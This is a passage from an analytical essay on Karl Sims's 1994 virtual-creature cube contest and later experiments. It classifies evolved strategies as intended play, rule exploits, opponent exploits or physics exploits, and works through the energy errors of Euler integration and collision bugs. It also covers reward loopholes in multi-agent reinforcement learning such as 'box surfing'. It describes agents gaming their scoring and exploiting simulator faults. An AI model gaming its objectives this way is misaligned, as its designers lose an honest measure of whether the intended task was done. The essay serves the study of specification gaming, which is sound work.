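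In one picture, a creature has just pushed its opponent away from the cube. This is an intended strategy, because the score rises when the opponent ends up further from the cube. In another, a large creature nudges the cube aside and then pins down a smaller opponent. The nudge is needed because an opponent pinned right beside the cube would still be close to it.

Pinning also achieves what the score was meant to reward, but it might work only on smaller opponents. The contest did not match creatures by size, and Sims does not say how the pinning creature did against rivals as heavy as itself. If it regularly lost to them, its win would look more like an opponent exploit.

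A third creature, shaped like an arm, jabs at its opponent and then curls around the cube. Curling is close to what the rules reward, which is touching the far side of the cube. The jab is also an intended strategy if it keeps the opponent back.

It is less certain whether the jab is aimed at anything. Sims says that most of the creatures behave much the same whatever their opponent does. An arm that swings forward on a fixed rhythm would appear to attack any creature in its path. A creature could in principle aim by sensing the light at its opponent's centre. Rerunning the match without the opponent would show whether the arm still jabbed, and moving the opponent would show whether the jab followed it.

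The crab-like creature walks well, but it continues blindly past the cube and over its opponent. This is more a poor strategy than an exploit, since walking past the cube usually lowers a creature's score. It could still win if it carried its opponent along and left it farther from the cube. For example, if it finished 3 units beyond the cube and its opponent finished 6 units away, it would score 1.33. A win like that would be a rule exploit, because the creature would have walked past the cube it was supposed to control. Sims doesn't report how its matches ended.

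### Moving the cube

Several two-armed creatures batted the cube to one side with one arm and caught it with the other. Sims considered this the most successful strategy in the group. It counts as intended by almost any standard, because the creature gets the cube, keeps it, and takes it out of its opponent's reach.

The strategy works so well partly because moving the cube defeats any opponent that relies on its starting position. Suppose the batting creature takes the cube 4 units sideways and holds it 1 unit from its centre. An opponent that reaches for the cube's old position ends up 4 units from it, and the batting creature scores 1.6.

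This strategy takes advantage of opponents that don't follow the cube when it moves. Most of Sims's creatures had this weakness, so using it was good play against them, though one could also call it an opponent exploit on a large scale. The strategy might not work as well in a population where following the cube was common.

A few creatures can follow the cube. One, shaped like an arm, pushes the cube aside and then uses its light sensors to keep reaching toward it. If the opponent moves the cube in a different direction, the arm gropes toward the new location. Of all the strategies Sims describes, this intended strategy depends least on a particular opponent, because the creature responds to the cube's position during the match.

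One larger creature beat some opponents by a large margin because it could walk away with the cube. This too is an intended strategy, and it fits the everyday meaning of control better than most of the others. Carrying the cube keeps the creature's own distance short while its opponent's grows, and both raise its score. If the creature holds the cube 1 unit away and its opponent is 9 units from the cube, the creature scores 1.8. However, it was slow to reach the cube and tended to lose to faster opponents.

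### Whether blocking is a rule exploit

Another two-armed creature covers the cube so that its opponent can't reach it. Of the strategies pictured, this one and the shoving are the easiest to call cheating.

The objection to these strategies is that they hardly amount to "control" of the cube. A creature that lies on the cube does nothing with it, and one that spends the match shoving its rival may hardly touch it. The scoring formula can favour such behaviour over grabbing the cube. A creature that finishes 3 units from the cube after driving its opponent out to 12 scores 1.6, while one that holds the cube at 1 unit with a rival at 1.5 scores only 1.2. Anyone who wanted to see creatures seize the cube could reasonably object to that.

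Sims's stated aim answers most of this complaint. He writes that the scoring encourages creatures to reach the cube but "also gives points for keeping the opponent away from it". The formula that selected these creatures includes the opponent's distance, which is evidence that he did not invent the aim to justify the results, even though he published both together. He could have scored only each creature's own distance, but he chose a measure that also rewarded interference.

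Covering the cube can also be defended as a legitimate strategy because a creature on top of the cube is touching it, and so meets the first half of the aim as well as the second. People would ordinarily say that a dog lying on a bone controls the bone. Nor does covering the cube earn an especially high score. If the creature's body keeps the opponent 2 units from the centre and its own distance is 1, it scores 1.33, less than the batting creature in the example above.

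Interference could fairly be called a rule exploit only if a creature won by it without ever getting near the cube, and only if Sims wanted creatures to both reach the cube and block their opponents. The formula permits such a win, but Sims describes no creature that won this way. The blocking and shoving he reports are therefore intended strategies.

### Counter-strategies that used one weakness

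The clearest exploits in the contest paper are opponent exploits, which Sims mentions only in general terms. Some counter-strategies took advantage of a specific weakness in the opponent's strategy, and the opposing species could foil them within a few generations by a minor adaptation.

Sims gives no individual example, but suppose a species always sweeps its arm in low from the left, and its rival evolves a low block on that side that stops the arm. The block can't stop anything that comes from above, so a small mutation that raises the arm by half a unit would let it clear the block, and the rival would lose its advantage.

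The quick collapse is good evidence for the classification. If a minor change to one species can defeat a strategy, the strategy must have depended on some detail of that species. Lasting success is harder to interpret, because a counter-strategy that permanently defeated its rivals only had to work against one line of descent and could still have failed against creatures from another run.

### The play-off

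After watching the results of many runs, Sims collected the best creatures and played them against each other in additional matches. This let him compare their strategies and see how well they adapted to types of opponent they had not met during their evolution.

The overall winner was one of the two-armed creatures that bat the cube aside and catch it. Sims attributes its success to how quickly it could whisk the cube away. It only narrowly beat the arm-like creature that follows the cube with its light sensors.

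The play-off is the paper's best evidence that the top creatures did not merely exploit particular opponents. A trick evolved against one rival would usually fail against an unfamiliar one with a different body and way of moving, so creatures that do well against a mixed field probably have a more general strategy. In Simione and Nolfi's terms, the play-off comes closer to testing global progress than the fitness plots do.

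The test is still limited. All the creatures came from the same simulator and had evolved with the cube in the same starting position, so they could share weaknesses, such as reaching for the cube's old position, that a wider test would have exposed. Sims doesn't say how many creatures took part, whether each competed against all the others, or how the two leading creatures did against each other.

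Sims also doesn't say how he decided the overall winner, and the method could affect how creatures with such different styles rank. Suppose the creature that walks away with the cube plays six matches, winning three with scores of 1.9 and losing three with scores of 0.7. Its average is 1.3. A faster creature that wins all six of its matches with scores of 1.2 would rank above it by number of wins but below it by average score.

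In a few further runs, Sims started each species from an existing creature so that it could evolve against a new type of opponent. He does not report separate results for these runs, though they could have shown how quickly a play-off winner lost its advantage once its opponents had time to adapt.

Sims suspected that his set-up did too little to favor adaptable creatures. With only one or two species, a population could cope with a new opponent by evolving a new fixed routine, so individual creatures did not need to adjust to their opponent during a match. He proposed using many species, so that a successful creature would have to beat more strategies. This would probably also make exploits that work only against particular opponents less useful.

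### Physics exploits among the published creatures

Sims reports no physics exploits among the competitors he describes. His simulator had some protection against them. It estimated the error in each step of the motion and adjusted the step's length accordingly, and it went back and took a shorter step if two colliding blocks would otherwise have overlapped too much.

Collisions are a plausible source of simulation errors. When slow-moving blocks touch, the program lets them overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a simulated spring. If an arm sank too far into the cube in a single step, the spring could throw the cube away with more energy than the arm had put in. It would be sensible to check the fast batting creature for this error by comparing the work its muscles did with the energy of the moving cube. Sims reports no such check, and nothing in his description suggests that the creature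 needed the error to win.

Sims picked the best results for display, so the absence of physics exploits from the contest paper is weaker evidence that none evolved. He also regarded the exploitation of bugs as an amusing but impractical way to debug a simulator. If a contestant had sped across the ground using energy created by a bug, he would have had every reason to fix the program and run the evolution again, and the paper would then look the same as it does now.

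### What the published results leave out

Most of what Sims reports about strategies is short descriptions of creatures he chose because they were successful or interesting. These descriptions show that a strategy such as covering the cube evolved at least once, but they give almost no indication of whether it evolved in 2% of runs or 60%.

Sims doesn't say how many runs there were or how many produced each strategy. He uses words such as "some", "others" and "a few" instead. He doesn't give frequencies for the cube matches in his video either. Opponent exploits could be especially underrepresented in the paper and video because they lasted a few generations at a time, and a creature that depended on one would have been unlikely to do well in the play-off.

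The contest paper also has few controls. Sims compared pairing schemes and numbers of species, but only by judging how interesting the results were. He reports no runs that changed the scoring formula, so it is unclear how much of the shoving and blocking came from rewarding creatures for their opponent's distance from the cube. Scoring only a creature's own distance might have reduced this behavior, but would not have removed the incentive completely, because under all-versus-best a creature that blocks the champion can still get closer to the cube than one that lets the champion take it away.

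Sims also does not report any runs in which creatures evolved to reach the cube alone. Such runs would help to identify which behaviours evolved only because there was an opponent. The winning creature batted the cube with one arm and caught it with the other. This behaviour may have evolved because it kept the cube away from rivals. It could also have begun as a clumsy two-armed grab that knocked the cube sideways, and then spread because most opponents did not follow the cube.

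## Outtakes and later testimony about physics bugs

In both 1994 papers, Sims warns that simulator bugs, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He names no creature, task, bug or run, but his remark that this can be an "often amusing" way to debug a simulator suggests that he had seen it happen.

In a real animal, muscles supply the energy for movement, and friction or water resistance takes it away. A simulator that makes a small error at every step can leave a moving body with more energy than its muscles supplied. If some movements cause more of this error than others, creatures that happen to make those movements score better and have more offspring, without needing to detect the bug.

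### Three exploits from the single-creature runs

Twenty-four years later, a collection by Lehman, Sims and colleagues described three exploits that Sims's creatures used and linked each to a particular task.

The toppling creatures came from Sims's first attempts to evolve walking, in which he scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some then somersaulted, which kept them moving forward.

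Both tricks raised a creature's score. When a rigid column 10 units tall pivots on its foot and falls flat, its centre moves 5 units sideways, an average of 0.5 units per second over the whole test. If it then turns end over end once more, its centre moves another 10 units, which triples its score. Relaxation removed this exploit of the rules.

The other two cases are physics exploits. In the swimming runs, some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to the Euler method, a simple way of calculating motion that Sims used at first. It worked well for ordinary movement, but its errors could accumulate when parts moved fast.

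In the jumping runs, the creatures exploited a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air.

Each bug suited the task in which it appeared. A creature could get a high jumping score from one good launch. A high swimming score required more than one big push, but a creature could repeat a twitch until the test ended.

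Lehman and colleagues report that after the programmers patched these exploits, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. They don't describe the patches, but the simulator in the published papers no longer uses the Euler method.

### How twitching can create energy

A physics program simulates motion in short time steps rather than continuously. At each step, it calculates the forces and then moves everything forward. The Euler method, the simplest way to do this, treats the speed and force at the start of a step as constant throughout it.

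The Euler method calculates forces at the start of each time step and holds them constant until the next. When a block moves back and forth on a spring without friction, the spring's pull should weaken during each step as the block approaches its resting position. Because the method holds the pull constant, the block gains too much speed. As the block moves away again, the pull should strengthen during each step, so holding it constant makes the block lose too little speed. The block gains energy in both directions.

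The size of the gain follows from a short calculation. Let x be the block's distance from its resting position, v its velocity and h the length of the time step. Let w be the spring's angular frequency, which measures how fast it swings, in radians per second. One Euler step gives

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The energy per unit of mass is (v² + w²x²)/2. Substituting the new values makes the terms that contain xv cancel, which leaves

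new energy = (1 + w²h²) × old energy

Since w²h² is positive, the energy rises at every step, wherever the block is in its swing. *Harmonic motion*, a Durham University physics lecture, derives the same result for a pendulum that swings through small angles. For the lecture's one-metre pendulum, the formula gives a false energy gain in one second of about 155 percent with time steps of a tenth of a second, about 10 percent with steps of a hundredth, and about 1 percent with steps of a thousandth. According to the lecture, shorter steps reduce the error, but it still shows up if the pendulum runs for long enough.

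The error compounds with each step. In an example from astrobytes-edu's course notes, *The Failure of Naive Integration*, the energy grows by only about 0.04 percent per step, but over many orbits this would make a simulated planet spiral away from its star.

The table shows a frictionless spring's energy after one second as a multiple of its starting energy. A time step of 1/30 second corresponds to one step per frame in Sims's published simulator, and 1/150 second to five.

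| Angular frequency, w | Swings per second | Energy with steps of 1/30 second | Energy with steps of 1/150 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 24 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 62,000 | 14 |

These numbers illustrate the method but do not reconstruct Sims's system, because his creatures had several joints and muscles, and Lehman and colleagues don't give the length of his time step. But the pattern fits the behaviour they describe. With steps of 1/30 second, a slow swing gains 14 percent in energy over one second, while a swing five times as fast ends that second with 24 times its original energy.

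Water resistance sharpens the contrast between slow and fast swings, and helps explain why the Euler method seemed to work for ordinary movement. Suppose drag should leave any swing with about 37 percent of its starting energy after one second. With steps of 1/30 second, the Euler method leaves a swing at w = 2 with about 42 percent, which would look normal in an animation. A swing at w = 10 should lose energy just as fast, but ends up with more than nine times its starting energy.

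Small parts are easier to move fast, and Sims's published rule for muscle strength increases their advantage by giving a small flipper on a large body a powerful muscle. Halving every dimension of the flipper leaves the muscle just as strong but makes the flipper 32 times easier to swing, because it has an eighth of the mass at half the distance from the joint.

The same change affects the springs that push a joint back when it bends past its limit. If a spring's stiffness stays the same, its angular frequency w rises by a factor of about 5.7. A flipper that would have bounced at w = 2 instead bounces at about w = 11, where the Euler method adds energy much faster.

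In Sims's simulated water, the resistance on a surface is proportional to its area and its speed against the water, so a flipper that beats faster also pushes harder. If a creature's stroke already drove it forward, the flipper's false energy would therefore make it swim faster without stronger muscles.

In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system with a commercial physics engine. When a creature's movements involved forces too great for the time step, errors sometimes built up until its parts appeared to fly off in random directions. That much false energy would be useless, so a successful twitch had to stay below that point, perhaps by coming in short bursts or by losing energy to the water about as fast as the bug supplied it.

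### How a collision can launch a creature

Sims's published simulator uses springs only for slow collisions. When two blocks collide at high speed, it applies an impulse, an instantaneous change in velocity that makes them bounce apart. Lehman and colleagues don't say how the faulty version worked, but an error in either method can create energy.

Suppose two perfectly bouncy blocks approach each other at 2 units per second. The impulse should send them apart at the same speed, a change of 4 units per second. If the blocks still overlap at the next step and the program applies the same impulse again, they separate at 6 units per second, with three times the correct speed and nine times the correct energy.

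A contact spring can add energy to a collision if a block sinks in too far before the program detects the overlap. For example, a 1-kilogram block that hits a fixed surface at 3 metres per second has 4.5 joules of energy, and a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre should stop it after 3 centimetres. With a time step of 1/30 second, however, the block can travel 10 centimetres before the program first detects the overlap. At that depth the spring holds 50 joules, about 11 times the block's original energy, which could lift the block about 5 metres instead of about half a metre.

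Corners are a plausible place for such mistakes. The program can push a block away from a flat face at a right angle to that face, but there is no obvious direction to push when two corners meet. A program that chooses badly may overestimate how far the blocks overlap or push them the wrong way.

A creature can't normally get off the ground just by hitting itself, since the two parts push on each other equally in opposite directions. But if the collision adds energy and one of the parts is resting on the ground, the creature can push off from the ground as it would with a leg. The faulty code may instead have pushed one part harder than the other, in which case the creature would gain momentum without pushing on anything else, even in mid-air.

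An early description suggests the second explanation. Witham (1997), in the mailing-list post *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, recalls a bug in Sims's physics that let creatures gain momentum by "clacking two parts together". But people often use "momentum" loosely, so the word alone isn't enough to establish how the bug worked.

### The published simulator and the cube matches

The physics program in the contest paper protects against both kinds of error. Sims calculates joint accelerations with roboticist Roy Featherstone's method, which takes computing time that grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. Taylor and Massey call this a reduced-coordinate approach. It describes a body by its joint angles instead of tracking every block separately, so calculation errors can't pull connected blocks apart.

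Sims uses the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method instead of the Euler method to turn accelerations into motion. Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg calculates the forces several times within each time step and combines the results to account for how the forces change during the step.

For the frictionless spring at w = 10, a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with steps of 1/30 second changes the energy by less than 0.1% in one second, while the Euler method with the same steps multiplies it by 24. If Sims ran all the published cube matches on the simulator he describes, the twitching exploit that Lehman and colleagues describe could not have worked in them.

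Sims may have started with the Euler method because it needs only one calculation of the forces per step, compared with six for the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method. Tom Ray, who later bred virtual creatures by choosing those that people found appealing, reports in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* that Sims told him physics took more than 95 percent of the computing time. A method that took several times as long per step would therefore have slowed down almost the whole project.

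As a side effect, the new method's adjustable step length could help remove violently twitching creatures from the cube contest. Twitching forced the program to take shorter steps, which made a creature's match slower to simulate. Sims gave a score of zero to the slowest few creatures in each generation, so a twitching creature could fail to breed even if some small error still favoured it.

Collisions are harder to rule out as a source of exploits. Sims's limit on how deeply blocks could overlap reduced the false energy but did not remove it. In the spring example above, a limit of 3 centimetres would have cut the excess from 50 joules to 4.5. His program also still allowed a creature to hit itself, so he did not get rid of the jumping bug by switching off collisions within a body. For connected blocks, the program ignored the half of the smaller block nearest the joint, so that the block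 could swing freely until its far end made contact.

The contest also added kinds of contact that were rare in the walking and jumping runs, where creatures mostly touched the ground and themselves. In a cube match, one creature's arm can squeeze the loose cube against the ground while another creature pushes it from the side, so several contact forces act on the cube at once. A bug that appeared only in this situation could have gone unnoticed during the earlier debugging, though Sims reports none.

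The order of the work makes it less likely that the original bugs affected even the early cube contests. The SIGGRAPH paper already describes the improved simulator and lists competition as an idea for future work. If Sims wrote it before running any contests, he had already replaced the Euler method when creatures first competed for the cube. He could have tried a few contests earlier without mentioning them, but nothing in either paper suggests that he did.

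### The outtakes and the television episode

Some of the cheating creatures were also on film. Sims mentions outtakes titled "Virtual Creature Bloopers" on the web page for his 1994 video, but he does not describe any of the creatures in them.

Sims also recommends an episode of *Scientific American Frontiers*, a science series on the American public broadcaster PBS, for its additional footage and for a discussion of the project by the presenter, the actor Alan Alda. The film channel TCM lists the episode, *Life's Big Questions*, as an hour long and dated 5 October 1994. The synopsis describes a programme about how the universe began, where life came from, how evolution works and whether robots will take over from humans, and does not mention Sims or a cube.

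It is unclear from these descriptions whether any of the outtakes come from a cube match. This would be easy to check in the footage, because the contest had two creatures and a cube, which Sims describes as green, while the other tasks had a single creature. A blooper with a green cube would be the first direct evidence of cheating in the contest. It would still need explanation, since a creature might topple onto the cube in a trial without the slanted starting plane, or because of a bug that Sims fixed before the published runs.

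Lehman and colleagues link to a video of the toppling walkers, and their drawings show one creature before its fall and at several moments during its somersault. The video and drawings support the walking story but are not evidence about the contest.

The rest of their collection doesn't contain a Sims cube match either. The closest of its 32 anecdotes in subject is about a robot arm that had to move a small cube around a table. The researchers had disabled the arm's gripper, but the arm learned to hit the cube in a way that forced the gripper open, and then grasped the cube. A different research group ran this experiment, which had no evolved creatures and no opponent.

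The collection, which Sims co-authored, contains no story about the contests. This is slight evidence that he didn't remember a striking case of cheating in them, since such a story would have suited the collection. But the organisers chose from a larger number of submissions, so he could have submitted one that they left out.

### How reliable the later account is

Sims knew his own runs first-hand, so his account is much better evidence than a story passed between other researchers. The main reasons for caution are the 24-year gap and the lack of supporting records. Lehman and colleagues don't give dates for the cheating runs, the number of runs each exploit affected, or measurements of the false energy.

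Of the three exploits, toppling has the most support, because Sims already mentioned it in the SIGGRAPH paper when he explained the settling step. The later account adds the somersaults and makes clear that toppling actually evolved and was not just a risk he foresaw. The ten-second test and speed-based score in the later account also match the paper, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the co-authors could have consulted the paper while writing.

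Witham posted his description of the collision bug on 24 December 1997, three years after the papers and more than 20 years before the collection appeared. He says Sims discovered the bug because creatures evolved to exploit it. Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, tells a similar story in which the creatures hit themselves with paddle-like appendages.

These versions show that the story predates Sims's 2018 account. They don't independently confirm it, because neither writer gives a source and both could have got it from Sims, directly or indirectly. They also don't confirm that the bug appeared in the jumping runs. Witham lists four goals that Sims selected for, including a two-player game he compares to grappling over a hockey puck, but doesn't say which of them the bug affected.

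Sims's account of the twitching swimmers has the least outside support. He doesn't mention using the Euler method in either 1994 paper, and his warning about energy leaks would fit many other bugs. But his explanation is specific and technically sound. The Euler method adds energy, much more when parts move fast, and the method he published is a natural replacement for it. An experienced programmer like Sims could have worked out a plausible cause long afterwards, but the simplest explanation is that he remembered it correctly.

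Sims could have misremembered which task each bug appeared in, so the collision bug that threw jumpers into the air could in principle have come from an early cube contest. All the tasks used much the same physics code, so a bug like this could also have thrown a contestant toward the cube. That would have helped the contestant, because the cube always lay in the same direction from its body at the start.

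This seems unlikely, because the jumping score rewarded launches into the air and the contest probably came later. A contestant that flew toward the cube would also have needed to stay near it until the eight seconds ended.

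## Later experiments that tested whether such exploits recur

Sims's papers leave out many details of his system, so later researchers had to write their own versions. In the doctoral thesis *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), Miconi calls the missing information an obstacle to replication. The rebuilt systems differ from the original in their physics code, creature bodies and breeding schemes, so researchers can't use them to confirm any particular exploit from 1994, but can test whether the same kinds of exploit appear in programs Sims didn't write.

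### Single creatures on other simulators

Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on ordinary PCs. They used a commercial physics engine, MathEngine, which advanced the simulation in steps of a twentieth of a second. They mostly bred swimmers and crawlers, and rewarded them for the distance they moved.

Some swimmers gave one big thrust and then coasted to a halt. This beat most of the random creatures in the early generations, and the population often failed to evolve past this strategy because no small mutation led to anything better. Taylor and Massey tried Sims's fix, which was to give extra weight to the end of the test. It helped but did not eliminate the problem.

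Other creatures started folded up and raised their score by unfolding in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass. Taylor and Massey tried scoring creatures by the body part that had moved least. When a folded chain opens out from one end, that end hardly moves, so the trick earns almost nothing. Both exploits came from the seemingly simple goal of moving forward.

The creatures in these runs exploded because of a fault in the physics simulation. Taylor and Massey don't say that exploding ever earned a high score, but their program counted the physics engine's warnings and stopped testing any creature that caused too many or whose parts moved implausibly fast. They expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need such checks, whichever engine it used. Tom Ray used the same engine to breed creatures for their looks, and he deliberately chose some whose parts flew apart and came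 back together as a result of the fault.

Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump, using a different simulator from Sims's. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. A jumper whose centre of gravity was halfway up its body would have scored about 14.5 centimetres, while a motionless uniform tower 30 centimetres tall would have scored 15.

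Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before. They had a heavy head on top of a long thin pole, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, and fell head first. The foot swung up as the body somersaulted, and its height counted as a high jump.

This second exploit worked because the program chose the block before the test and kept measuring the same one. Sims's jumping score used the creature's lowest part. If his program recalculated which part was lowest at every moment, an upside-down pole would have scored badly, because its head would have been the lowest part. Lehman and colleagues don't report how Krcah fixed the second version.

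Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells and found a physics exploit much like the ones in Sims's runs. To save computing time, their simulator based the length of each robot's time steps on its number of cells. Robots with more cells got shorter steps, on the assumption that they were less stable. Robots evolved with only a few cells, which gave them long steps. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, and the program pushed them out with a strong upward force. This free energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

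If the ground's force on a cell worked like a simple spring, doubling the time step made a cell moving at a given speed sink twice as deep, and the spring stored four times as much energy. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the time step was calculated. Unlike the time step in Sims's published simulator, Cheney's depended on the number of cells in the robot, which a mutation could change directly.

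A commercial game engine had a similar fault. In the video game NERO, robots evolve during play as players train them. Players can put up walls for the robots to learn to walk around. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the Torque engine and fixed it, after which the robots walked around the walls.

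Some evolved behaviour surprised its designers but still achieved the intended goal. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami bred creatures to throw a block as far as possible, using the free Open Dynamics Engine (ODE). One creature started on top of the block, somersaulted, and released it at the top of the turn. Another spun the block with two arms so that it travelled further after landing. Miconi reports, however, that Chaumont and colleagues had to adjust both the simulation and the fitness function extensively because of the engine's inaccuracies.

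### The cube contest rebuilt

Miconi and Channon, who also used ODE, made the closest replication of the cube contest. In the version in Miconi's thesis, two species of 100 creatures played matches of 150 simulated seconds, almost 19 times as long as Sims's.

Many of the strategies resemble the ones Sims reported. One creature closed its two arms around the cube, and bumps on the arms locked its grip. Another pinched the cube and backed away with it while its opponent followed. A third circled past the cube and cut its opponent off. One creature knocked the cube away with a constantly rotating arm, much as Sims's champion batted it away with an arm. But the creature's opponent eventually pushed it aside and got between it and the cube.

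Miconi found no "troublesome" physics exploits after tuning the engine, which he describes as a long process of trial and error. He does not list the exploits he saw before then. Small ones may have remained, since he excludes only "troublesome" exploits and seems to have judged by watching the creatures.

Two of the engine's settings accounted for most of the difference. The error reduction parameter is the share of any overlap between two bodies, or any gap in a joint, that the engine is set to correct in each time step. Miconi set it to 0.015, far below ODE's default of 0.2. The other setting lets contacts and joints give slightly.

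A rough calculation shows why a low value helps. Leaving aside the second setting, the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart at a speed of

speed = error reduction parameter × depth of overlap / time step

With Miconi's time step of a hundredth of a second, the default setting pushes apart blocks that overlap by 3 centimetres at 60 centimetres per second, but his setting does so at only 4.5. Energy depends on the square of speed, so his setting cuts the energy of the push by a factor of almost 180, and a creature that forced one block into another would gain very little energy. The drawback is that overlaps last longer, taking almost half a second to shrink by half, compared with about three hundredths of a second at the default.

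Opponent exploits were much harder to get rid of. In their early runs with Sims's all-versus-best scheme, Miconi and Channon kept seeing what they call "sensor hijacking". A creature would evolve an effective way of moving that depended on the signal from a sensor measuring the distance to its opponent. Some creatures had come to rely on this signal, while in others the connection was an accident that selection had never removed. If the opponent was in the wrong place for the creature's control network to work properly, the movement broke down.

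The opposing species could therefore win by doing almost nothing. Miconi and Channon report that the winner often just stayed still or fell on its side. If both creatures start 5 units from the cube and the disrupted one wanders to 8 units away, the one that never moved scores 1.23 under Sims's formula.

Sims never describes a creature winning this way, without getting near the cube. It is an opponent exploit because it works only on creatures with that wiring, though anyone who wanted the contest to reward reaching the cube could also call it a rule exploit. Falling over helped here by confusing the opponent, which is a different advantage from the one Sims worried about, and his slanted plane can't prevent it.

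Sims's own creatures may have been less vulnerable, since most of them hardly responded to their opponents. The few that tracked the cube sensed the light inside it, so an opponent would have had to move the cube to affect them.

Miconi and Channon removed half the sensors, leaving only those that measured distance along one axis of each block. They also let only 20 percent of each generation survive, instead of 50, and changed other settings. The problem became much less common, but because they made these changes together, it is unclear how much each one helped.

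Another weakness remained under all-versus-best, where a creature that barely scraped the cube away in one lucky match could become champion even if it would fail in most others. The whole opposing species would then be scored against it. If ten creatures in a species have a trick that works one time in ten, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given generation. This can happen without any error in the physics, because a tiny change can also make real collisions turn out very differently.

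Miconi and Channon's own algorithm tests creatures repeatedly, so one lucky win matters less. It produced steadier progress but took longer to evolve good creatures. Miconi and Channon never saw a completely useless champion in runs that used it.

### Creatures that hit each other

Miconi then removed the cube and evolved creatures to fight. He presented this work again in *In Silicon No One Can Hear You Scream* (2008). He still used the ODE engine, but had to invent a rule for damage because a creature gained nothing by attacking under realistic physics. When two equally hard blocks collide, each pushes on the other with the same force, so the attacker would be hurt as badly as its victim.

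His program therefore determined which block had struck the other. At each collision, it paused the match, let one block move for a single time step while holding the other still, and measured how much deeper the two overlapped. It then put the blocks back and repeated the test with the other block moving. The program treated the block that pushed in deeper as the striker and damaged the other in proportion to the speed of the collision.

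Damage under this rule does not depend on mass, so a light arm does as much damage as a heavy one at the same speed. That may help explain why whip-like limbs were common. One frequent design had a tail heavy enough to stay on the ground while an arm at the other end spun and drove the head in a circle, hitting anything within reach. Others rammed their opponents repeatedly. Miconi welcomed these as effective ways to fight, so they count as intended strategies.

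The creatures started very close together, without a slanted plane, so a tall one could have won by falling on its opponent. To discourage this, Miconi ignored all damage during the first tenth of the match. A delay works here, unlike in the cube contest, because damage adds up over the whole match.

Miconi calculated a creature's score by subtracting the damage it suffered from the damage it inflicted, dividing the result by the total of the two, and adding 1. The formula was modelled on Sims's and, like his, depends only on proportions. A creature that inflicts 10 units of damage and suffers 2 scores 1.67, while one that lands a single light tap and is never hit scores 2, the maximum. A creature could exploit this by tapping its rival once and running away, but Miconi reports no such case, and describes creatures that tried to do as much damage as possible without moving far.

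Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, describe the fighting between Miconi's creatures as essentially target following, in which the collisions happen to earn points. Miconi's own account suggests that the creatures didn't even do much following. They made very little use of their sensors for detecting others, because they didn't need to follow an opponent that started within reach.

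### Contests between trained bodies

Most later contests did not evolve the body. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) used two fixed bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, in the physics engine MuJoCo. It trained their control networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn more reward. The bodies raced to opposite goals, wrestled in a ring, blocked each other's way, or took and defended penalty kicks.

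The trained bodies learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents, although they were not directly rewarded for these skills. None of this requires a fault in the physics. In their reward rules, however, the designers dealt with the same problem that Sims had with toppling, since a body can sometimes get the right result in an unwanted way.

In the penalty contest, a successful defender earned 1,000 points. Bansal and colleagues added 500 if it touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing at the end, because they found this made the defending look more realistic. They don't describe what defenders did without the bonuses, but the change suggests that the plain reward allowed saves they didn't want, such as falling across the goal.

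The blocking contest's scoring has a similar loophole. A blocker that stops its opponent earns 1,000 points if it is standing at the end and 0 if it isn't, and it loses 1,000 if the opponent gets past. A blocker that stays on its feet and succeeds 40 percent of the time would therefore lose an average of 200 points per match. It would do better to lie across the path if that always stopped the opponent, because it would then score 0. Staying on its feet would be better only if it succeeded that way more than half the time. This comparison is calculated from the rules, and Bansal and colleagues do not report the behaviour.

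They also found that when each body trained only against the latest version of its opponent, one side became better early on and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable and produced more robust behaviour. Sims's all-versus-best scheme has the same weakness, since it too relies on one recent opponent. The finding fits Kumar and colleagues' results with Core War programs.

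The hide-and-seek contest that Dharna and colleagues retell comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). It also ran in MuJoCo, with simple round bodies that could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. Neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

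The table gives the order in which new strategies appeared.

| Games played, approximately | New strategy | Does it need unrealistic physics? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away | No |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | No |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | No |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | No |
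| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | Yes |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building | No |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge, and were surprised by what they call "box surfing". A seeker dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode it across the arena.

In the simulation, an agent could apply a force to move itself even when it wasn't on the ground. If it held on to the box underneath it, that force moved both of them. A real body couldn't do this. Someone standing on a trolley can't move it by pulling on its handle, because their feet push the trolley just as hard in the opposite direction.

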